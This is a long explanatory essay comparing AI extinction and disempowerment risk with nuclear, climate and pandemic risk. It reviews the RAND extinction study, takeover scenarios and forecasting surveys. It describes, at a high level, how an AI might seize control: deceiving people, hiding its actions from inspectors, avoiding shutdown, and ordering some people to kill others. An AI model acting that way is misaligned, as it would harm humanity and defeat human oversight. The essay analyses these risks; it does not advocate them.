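*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer and two colleagues (RAND, May 2025), tries to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. It examines whether an AI could kill every human being, not whether it would want to. It doesn't count the collapse of society as extinction if anyone survives.

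They considered three means that AI might use to cause human extinction. Nuclear weapons would probably not be enough, even if an AI launched all of them. Pathogens could be enough. The team thought it was probably possible to design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help it spread quickly around the world. But the AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

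The third means was deliberate damage to the climate. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, but some greenhouse gases are much more powerful and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them would make all of Earth uninhabitable for people. Factories make more plastic than that every year, so the amount is not impossible, but an AI would have to organise the production without inspectors noticing or people shutting the plants down.

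Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that would do it, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintain its computers and power supply had died.

They thought the attempt would fail unless the AI had all four abilities. They called each scenario immensely challenging and said that none could happen by accident. But they couldn't rule out extinction, and they thought someone might build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

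The four requirements aren't independent, which makes the list less reassuring. An AI that was very good at persuading people could use that skill to get control of a factory, then use the factory to make itself less dependent on people. The first requirement may not be necessary if Soares is right that extinction could be a side effect of an AI pursuing some other goal.

### The reply to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It asked why a future AI should limit itself to the three means that RAND had analysed. It called predicting the plans of something vastly cleverer than oneself "not exactly a confidence-inspiring methodology". RAND's work can show that known weapons would probably fail if used in the ways its three researchers thought of, but not what a better planner would do or what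 new weapons it might invent.

The Observatory also thought RAND had looked at the wrong kind of attack. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of about 9 million. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill the rest, by whatever means it chose.

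The example is only partly comparable to an AI takeover. The Dutch were also losing to an army on the ground, and they surrendered to people who needed Dutch farms, railways and officials to keep working. Armies from elsewhere drove the Germans out five years later, but if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be nobody elsewhere to help. A takeover therefore looks harder for software than it was for an army, but the result also looks more permanent.

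One reader asked the Observatory for a concrete strategy that an AI could use, arguing that even a superhuman system would have only a limited set of tools. The Observatory replied that an AI in control could order some of the population to kill the others, as the organisers of past genocides did. This explains how control could lead to extinction, but not how an AI would gain control.

Eric Xing's objection that one mistake can ruin an attempt to make a virus is about that earlier step. Scripps News quotes him as saying that otherwise "drug design would be very easy". Drug companies employ thousands of experts and use powerful computers, yet most of their candidate drugs fail in tests on people. A cleverer designer would make fewer mistakes but would still need real experiments. Those take time, materials and somewhere to do them, each of which gives people a chance to notice the attempt.

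Soares suggested that an AI could work in an automated biological laboratory, without having to trick a person into helping. He also worries about robots that can build power stations and factories for making more robots, after which an AI would no longer need people. Scripps News points out that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own deadlines for selling humanoid robots, which would be easier than getting them to build one another. An AI would still need human help with this physical work today, but that limit isn't permanent. Xing's objection will be much weaker if laboratories and factories become fully automated for ordinary commercial reasons.

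### Losing control without mass death

An AI takeover might kill nobody and still leave people permanently disempowered, meaning that they could not regain control for as long as humanity existed. Suppose AI systems ran the world's farms, power stations, police and armies, gave everyone food and medical care, and prevented anyone from taking back control. A farmer could still marry and plant her fields, but if the systems were going to flood her valley, she couldn't appeal, vote them out or overthrow them.

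Climate change can make people poorer, but unlike an AI takeover, it doesn't itself put a new ruler in power. A nuclear war might lead to a dictatorship, but dictators eventually die, quarrel with their generals or lose to foreign armies. AI systems could copy themselves, might not need officials who could change sides, and would have no foreign enemies if they controlled every country. They could still break down or fight each other, so a takeover wouldn't necessarily be permanent.

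Willis and colleagues included human disempowerment among the possible consequences of AI but found little evidence for judging how likely it is. Their report also lists ways to recover from hazards, such as stockpiling food before a nuclear war, but the entry for AI is "not applicable" because the researchers were too unsure what an AI catastrophe would look like.

People who care most about humanity's long-term future often say permanent disempowerment is about as bad as extinction, since in both cases people lose the chance to decide what becomes of them. Disempowered people would also survive only as long as AI systems allowed it. One researcher quoted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that humanity "could be completely disempowered and go extinct", either quickly or gradually.

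How bad permanent disempowerment would be depends on the ruler. Most people would surely rather live under a kind ruler they could never remove than die along with their children. Billions of people could still have friendships, music and interesting work, as could many generations after them. But a cruel ruler that kept people alive could be worse than extinction. Someone who thinks a particular version of disempowerment is half as bad as extinction should treat a 4% chance of it like a 2% chance of extinction. They can't make this adjustment if a forecast gives only a combined figure for both outcomes.

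The table compares the hazards. The entries on recovery are judgements, since nobody has seen a global civilisation collapse.

| Hazard | Has anyone observed the mechanism? | Modelled deaths | Chance of recovery | Does the threat adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Partly: burning cities and smoke in the stratosphere, but not nuclear winter | From under 300 million to over 5 billion, but far fewer if little soot rises | Good where people can still farm | Only while people are fighting |
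| Climate change | Yes for current warming, no for the extremes | About 83 million by 2100 from temperature alone, with 4.1°C of warming; no accepted figure for the extremes | Good, though fewer places would be habitable | No |
| Natural pandemic | Yes | Even the worst on record left most of humanity alive | Very good | Yes, by evolving, but it can't plan |
| Engineered pathogen | Partly: laboratory escapes and small attacks | No reliable figure; possibly nearly everyone | Good if isolated communities escape | Yes, by evolving, and the attackers can plan |
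| AI that kills people | No | No reliable figure; RAND couldn't rule out everyone | Poor while the AI keeps control | Yes, by planning |
| Permanent disempowerment by AI | No | Possibly none | None, by definition | Yes, by planning |

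## What forecasts and surveys say, and how far to trust them

Scientists can estimate the risk from natural hazards by looking at the past. Our species is about 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 0.1% chance of wiping us out in each century, our chance of lasting this long would have been

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 5%

so the true risk is probably lower than 0.1%. Only survivors can do this sum, which makes a clean record somewhat less reassuring than it looks. It also hardly helps with nuclear weapons, which have existed for 81 years, or with superhuman AI, which doesn't exist yet.

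For newer dangers, researchers can break the path to disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities, as Carlsmith did for AI. They can model the physical damage, as scientists who study nuclear winter do. Or they can ask people for their best guess. The best-known comparisons of AI with other hazards come from such guesses.

The table below has four of these comparisons. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed people at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. Ord published his personal estimates in *The Precipice*. The last two rows come from a 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament. Except for Ord's, each figure is the median, or middle, answer in its group.

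| Who | Year | Outcome and period | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Climate change | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference | 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1% | 2% | No figure | 19% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament specialists | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | No figure | 6% |
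| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | No figure | 1% |

People at the 2008 conference thought weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, were as likely as AI to cause extinction. Few lists of existential risks feature nanotechnology so prominently now. It developed more slowly than its enthusiasts had expected, and researchers moved on to other worries, though nobody had proved it safe. AI has developed faster than expected, so it may well stay prominent, but the nanotechnology example shows how much these lists depend on what people are talking about at the time.

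### Ord's estimates and what he changed

Ord's figures are his own judgments, formed by reading widely and consulting specialists. He warned that any of them could easily be three times too high or too low. They also allow for the efforts he expected people to make against each danger. Without those efforts, he would have put the total risk at about one in three instead of one in six.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord explained why he saw less risk from climate change and more from nuclear war, but didn't give new numerical estimates. The highest emissions paths looked less likely and scientists had narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, while Russia had invaded Ukraine and a new arms race seemed possible. COVID-19 had exposed how badly governments respond to pandemics, but it had also led to much faster vaccine development. On AI, he was encouraged that language models learn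 a lot about human values from their training data, but the companies building them had started to race each other.

The 2020 figures are one well-informed person's estimates from before ChatGPT, the war in Ukraine and most of the pandemic, though people still quote them as if they were current.

### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. The organisers wanted to learn whether people who disagreed about existential risk could change each other's minds. Two analysts sorted the specialists by their publications and work history, and a third settled cases where the two analysts disagreed.

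Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of either specialists or superforecasters, where they compared reasons and could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read another team's forecasts and arguments.

Paying people for accurate forecasts of human extinction by 2100 is difficult. The organisers instead paid participants for accurate answers to short-range questions, for arguments that other participants found persuasive, and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

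Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but the specialists' estimate was about eight times as high. Specialists ranked engineered pathogens second, while superforecasters ranked nuclear war second and thought it more than seven times as likely to cause extinction as engineered pathogens. Ord, by contrast with the superforecasters, put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 33 times the risk from nuclear war, although he was estimating a broader kind of catastrophe than extinction.

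The pathogen figures deserve extra caution. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the main tournament had no question about extinction from pathogens because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information, so the organisers asked about it separately. There is no figure for man-made climate change, although participants did forecast temperatures and the price of clean energy.

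The ranking also changes with the definition of disaster. Asked how likely each hazard was to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, specialists still put AI first, at 12%, compared with 8% for nuclear war. Superforecasters put nuclear war first, at 4%, compared with about 2% for AI, but they thought an AI disaster was much more likely than a nuclear war to leave nobody alive.

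Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. People who weigh evidence carefully should move closer to agreement when they share it. Karger and colleagues think the participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, which is easier when nobody will be able to check a forecast for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future and overestimated how worried other people were.

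There were also practical problems. In the discussion below the announcement, one participant remembered spending about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for comments, by which time they had largely forgotten their reasoning. Another wanted to talk to opponents directly instead of leaving written comments. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The specialists who stayed were probably unusual, since most experts on nuclear weapons or viruses would not spend months debating human extinction with strangers.

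About 42% of the specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has long treated AI as a leading danger. The specialists' 3% is therefore not the view of a typical AI scientist, but this doesn't make them wrong, since people may join the movement because they find its arguments convincing.

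### Why the two sides disagree

The institute later ran a smaller, more direct study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The researchers chose 22 people who were either very worried about AI or very sceptical, and gave them eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

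The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides, which was roughly twenty percentage points, by only about one point. Both sides mostly agreed on what would happen in the next few years, so events in that period could do little to settle their disagreement.

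The two groups were much closer on the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics apparently expected powerful systems to arrive later, or people to have longer to deal with them. That difference in timing would still matter a lot to a funder, because a danger several centuries away leaves far more time for research.

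The institute has also run a separate study of nuclear risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), 110 nuclear experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and 41 superforecasters gave 1%. The superforecasters' answer is hard to reconcile with the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear war killing at least 800 million people by 2100. If the yearly risk stayed the same, 1% by 2045 would become only about 3.6% by 2100, even though the 2024 question covered much less deadly wars as well. The two groups of superforecasters were partly different, and the risk could rise after 2045, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat these forecasts as precise.

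### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters badly. The table shows the probability they had given to what happened.

| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
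| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on these four questions, but this is only weak evidence that they are more likely to be right about extinction. Someone who expects everything about AI to be dramatic will forecast well whenever AI advances quickly, whether or not they understand how it might kill anyone. Defeating humanity would also take far more capability than solving olympiad problems. Still, anyone whose low estimate of extinction risk depended on slow progress should raise it.

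Across all 38 questions, specialists forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the specialists had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 600,000 tonnes from specialists and 320,000 from superforecasters.

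Individual forecasters did not even beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Those rules do well in calm periods because most unlikely events don't happen, but they would be useless for predicting a catastrophe that breaks every trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than one person's forecast, which is the best argument for paying more attention to group medians than to any individual, however famous.

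The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range views to trust more, but the most and least accurate participants held similar views about extinction from every hazard, with correlations close to zero. Some questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and specialists at 9%. These answers may be more informative, but they still won't show which of two accurate forecasters was right about 2100.

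### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much larger and broader group. It asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal when AI will reach various abilities and how good or bad the results may be. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the paper came out only in September 2026.

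| Year of survey | People in the analysis | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or something similarly bad | Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

Estimates of the danger rose less between 2023 and 2024 than the apparent doubling of the median suggests. Most people answer in round numbers, so a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. In 2024 the share was 51%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The average answer to the most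 general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, though almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In 2024, 83% were substantially worried about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. They were split almost evenly on whether faster, slower or unchanged progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which over half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of 2026, but the two surveys also asked different people different questions.

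Small changes in wording can have a large effect on forecasts. AI Impacts asks one group of respondents when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another when every occupation will be fully automatable. In 2024 the first group's answer was 2042 and the second group's was 2098, though the two should be similar because an occupation is made up of tasks.

The extinction questions have a similar problem. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of three versions. The general version asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The second asks only about cases where people can't control the AI, and the third is the general version limited to the next 100 years. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the total.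 Yet in 2023 the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general version. Describing a specific danger seems to make it easier to imagine, and so more believable.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of the questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace concedes that the phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes it impossible to tell how much of the 5% or 10% is for extinction. Some respondents wrote comments about other disasters, and she suspects that the share for literal extinction is low. A headline that gives either figure as the chance that AI kills everyone therefore misreports the survey.

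### Who answers

About nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 didn't reply. If they all thought the risk was zero, the average for everyone invited would be just under 2%, compared with 18% among those who replied. That is very unlikely, but the response rate alone can't rule it out.

Grace has better evidence on this point. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, so most recipients wouldn't have known that the survey asked about extinction. Of those who answered any question in 2023, 95% reached the end. The strongest evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than humans. They had no obvious reason to take part out of worry about AI, and their median was also 5%, so alarmed volunteers alone didn't produce the result. But this group's median could equally mean that people who have barely considered a question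 tend to write 5%.

The AI Impacts survey also probably reaches too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where it finds respondents. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern in their own words, only 3% mentioned existential risk. Asking people about a specific danger measures something different from asking them to name one, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance when asked and still not think of it unprompted.

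Self-selected groups give far higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential security gave a median 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that the organisers had invited people partly for sharing certain ideas, recommended reading by the best-known supporters of those ideas, and then polled them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found an even higher median, between 40% and 60%, among people who came to hear a discussion of AI risk at Harvard. The Harvard question was based on the one AI Impacts used in 2023, but it added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in.

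### What the public says

In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). But when Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) asked Americans for a percentage in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century from any cause was 5%. People in their studies thought preventing extinction should be society's highest priority only if the chance were around 30% or higher.

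Most of that gap must come from differences between the questions, because few people would call something with a 5% chance "somewhat likely". YouGov set no time limit, and "destroy humanity" can mean many things. People may also say "likely" to express worry, without having a number in mind.

When the tournament's organisers surveyed members of the public, estimates of the chance of extinction varied greatly with how the question was asked. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. The examples might have lowered the first group's answers, or the percentage scale might have raised the other group's, since people rarely use percentages for anything below 1%.

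Grace doubts that this undermines her surveys. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought hard about the subject give figures similar to or slightly higher than the rest, which would be odd if reflection made their estimates shrink to almost nothing. These are good replies, and a staff member of the institute also thought specialists and superforecasters were probably less affected than the public. But nobody knows how much less, and even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of hundreds.

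### Very small probabilities

The difference between specialists and superforecasters is minor compared with the differences between individuals. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, converted every participant's forecast into a yearly risk:

a = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78)

In this formula, p is the chance of extinction from 2023 to 2100, a period of 78 years, and a is the yearly risk, assuming it stays constant. The table below converts his yearly figures back into approximate totals for the whole period. Excluding answers of exactly zero, nine in ten forecasts fall between the low and high columns.

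| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in a million | 1% | 37% |
| Nuclear war | 7 in a million | 0.1% | 4% |
| Any cause | 10 in a million | 2% | 49% |

When answers differ this much, the method of combining them matters as much as the answers. If five people put a risk at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the median is 1%, but the ordinary average is 7% because the 30% answer dominates it. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.4%. An insurer would want the average, since it gives the expected loss if each person is equally likely to be right. A journalist reporting what a typical forecaster thinks would want the median. Some arguments about published figures are actually about which method to use.

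Grilo has since argued that even the low nuclear estimates were too high. In a 2024 post, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, he put the yearly chance that nuclear war causes extinction at about 6 in a trillion, roughly two million times lower than the tournament median. He used a chain of estimates, from the chance of a nuclear war to the chance that the resulting famine leaves nobody alive. The last probability has to be very small, since more than a billion people still have food in even the most severe famine models.

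He may be right that extinction from nuclear war is far less likely than most forecasters think. But no argument about cities, soot and human behaviour is reliable enough to support a figure like 6 in a trillion. The overall risk is

risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument flawed) × risk if flawed

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that the yearly risk would then be 1 in 100,000, close to the tournament median. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100 million for the second part of the formula alone, which is more than a thousand times Grilo's figure. Once a calculated risk is very low, the chance of a mistake matters more than the calculated number. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point about reassuring calculations in physics in *Probing the Improbable* (2010).

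### Forecasts that nobody can score

Weather forecasters become accurate because they find out every day whether it rained. People forecasting extinction get no feedback until it is too late to use it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) acknowledged before the tournament began that forecasting contests are a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-range substitutes for the long-range questions are hard to find.

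Waiting until 2100 would hardly help. A forecaster who says 3% expects humanity to survive AI with a probability of 97%, and one who says 0.38% expects it with a probability of 99.62%. If humanity does survive, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a ratio of

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

which is almost nothing. Someone who had started out thinking the two were equally credible would end the century thinking there was a 51% chance that the second was the better forecaster.

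Researchers have tried to get around this by asking people to predict what others will say, because those predictions can be checked soon. In the tournament, the participants who were best at this gave lower estimates of extinction from every cause, but they may only have been better at judging people. Such questions are also easy to misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the first report on its panel of AI experts after readers noticed that one question had asked people to predict the panel's opinion, but the report gave the answers as ordinary probabilities. The discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the correction.

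### What the numbers can support

The absolute estimates are too unreliable to support many conclusions. People who studied the same arguments for months gave estimates of the chance of extinction from AI that ranged from one in a million to more than one in three, and no test available this century will show who was right. The difference between an estimate of 3% and one of 5% is noise, so it would be a poor basis for a government's AI budget.

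Comparisons between hazards are more reliable than estimates for single hazards. People in the tournament who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, so some of their disagreement was about how fragile humanity is in general. Dividing one hazard's figure by another's removes some of that disagreement. Specialists rated extinction from AI 5.5 times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, and superforecasters rated it 5.1 times as likely, even though the two groups' estimates of the AI risk itself differed eightfold. The close match is partly luck, since the specialists on AI and those on nuclear weapons were different people.

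That ranking comes from forecasts that ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, and it applies only to extinction. Superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI as a cause of mass death. Grilo's figures also suggest that the ranking depends on who is asked, since the most sceptical estimates are several times higher for nuclear war than for AI. The tournament didn't include climate change, so ranking it well below AI depends mainly on Ord's judgement and on the physical evidence that warming is unlikely to kill everyone.

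The surveys support a more modest claim, which is that many AI researchers think AI could end in disaster. Thousands of them have answered in four rounds since 2016, including many who had barely considered the question. About half of those who answered in 2024 put the risk at 10% or more. They can still be wrong, as researchers repeatedly were about how soon AI would be able to do things, but anyone who says the danger is negligible now has to explain why so many of them disagree.

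## How AI changes the other risks, and what counts as AI risk

Forecasters who estimate the risks from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens separately have to decide which estimate should include a nuclear war that starts because an AI system mistakes something harmless for a missile. People who regard AI as a risk multiplier think much of the danger comes from mixed cases like this. If they are right, ranking the hazards separately can be misleading even when every number is correct.

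The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) treats the threats it covers as connected problems that governments can't solve "in isolated silos". The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a product of expert meetings held with the Future of Life Institute, applies the same thinking to AI. It traces the danger to the way capable tools interact with the institutions that use them, and it borrows a formula from national security:

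risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the people who might do harm and what they can do. Vulnerability covers the weak points in technology and institutions, and consequence is the resulting damage. AI could raise all three at once. It might help more people attack a power grid, fill the control rooms with software that nobody fully understands, and leave the operators less time to react. If risk is the product of the three factors, a rise of only 20% in each would raise it by 73%, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. Defenders could cut the risk almost in half by reducing each factor by 20%.

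None of this requires an AI with goals of its own. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is a normal technology can still worry about how it affects a nuclear crisis.

### Nuclear war

In a widely publicized study from February 2026, researchers at King's College London found that language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, argues that this worry is misplaced because no political leader would let AI make that decision. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. AI systems also have no past nuclear wars to learn from, and an enemy could feed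 them false data.

These are good reasons to think people will keep giving the launch orders, but those people depend on machines to tell them what is happening. In the 1983 false alarm, the Soviet system detected sunlight passing through clouds and reported it as missiles. Petrov doubted the warning partly because the system was new and partly because five missiles seemed too few for an American attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that it is hard to explain how neural networks reach their conclusions, so a future officer might have less basis for judging whether a warning is real.

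A more accurate warning system could still be more dangerous if people trusted it too much. As an invented example, suppose a new system produces a tenth as many false alarms as the old one. Because it is so rarely wrong, officers believe one in two of its false alarms, whereas they used to believe one in a hundred. They then believe five times as many false alarms as before, since 0.1 × 0.5 is five times 0.01.

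Leaders may also have less time to think. According to AI Frontiers, they have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide how to respond. Boost-glide missiles, which use AI to steer around sensors and defences, could cut this to less than ten minutes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous ideas in the first few days and later dropped them.

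If a cyberattack disrupted a network that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect missiles or command its forces, the state's leaders might think a nuclear strike was coming. A cyberattack disrupted satellite internet across Ukraine just before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia. AI could make attacks on military networks easier, though an attacker would still have to get into systems that are often cut off from the public internet.

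Attacks with ordinary weapons can have the same effect. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers. Wilfred Wan, who directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction, writes in the Global Challenges Foundation's report that AI was probably used to train the drones. He thinks the result could have been catastrophic if Russia had seen the raid as a deliberate Western attempt to weaken its nuclear forces. Russia didn't respond with nuclear weapons, so the case is also evidence that governments can show restraint after such an attack.

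Four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, have considered how AI might lead to a major war. As RAND summarises their article, they found six possible routes:

- AI gives one country such an advantage that its leaders see a chance for aggression.
- A country attacks because it fears that a rival will soon have such an advantage.
- AI makes war cheaper in lives and money, and so more tempting.
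- AI causes unrest at home, and leaders start a war to distract people from it.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
- AI advisers give leaders false information or overly aggressive advice.

They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and human oversight and crisis hotlines catch some mistakes. These restraints have worked for decades, which is better evidence than a simulated crisis in which a language model's decisions have no real consequences.

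But AI could add noticeably to the risk of nuclear war even if such a war remained unlikely. In the 2024 study of nuclear forecasts, experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. If AI made such a war a fifth more likely, the chance would rise to 6%. The RAND researchers' reasons for doubt are compatible with an increase of that size, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

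### Pandemics

Researchers have better estimates for disease. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic, on purpose or by accident, that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If these annual rates stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be 3% and 14% respectively.

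Most participants thought AI wouldn't pass the test until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had passed it by April 2025.

The experts also expected stronger precautions to reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards much harder to get around and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. The lower estimate assumes that governments pass and enforce such laws.

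In a 2025 trial, a nonprofit called Active Site tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt several tasks, some using only the internet and the others also using AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many novices would complete all three of the most important tasks. The median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the actual results were 6.6% and 5.2%. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

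The trial is reassuring, but it was small. If the two groups were about the same size, only about five people succeeded without AI and four with it, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI, compared with 5% without it.

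Brent and McKelvey (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, they argue that safety tests overrate the importance of hands-on experience. They judged the guidance models gave, whereas the trial measured what beginners achieved with help from models. The trial is therefore better evidence about beginners, but it can't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

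*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses another model to estimate that substantial AI help could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.1% to 0.6%. That would mean about 10,000 extra deaths a year on average, though most years would have none. The uncertainty is high, as it is in all these forecasts.

None of these numbers is an estimate of existential risk. Estimating the risk of extinction from these forecasts would also require estimating how often such an epidemic would kill nearly everyone, and there is much less evidence for that.

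### How AI could make other disasters less likely

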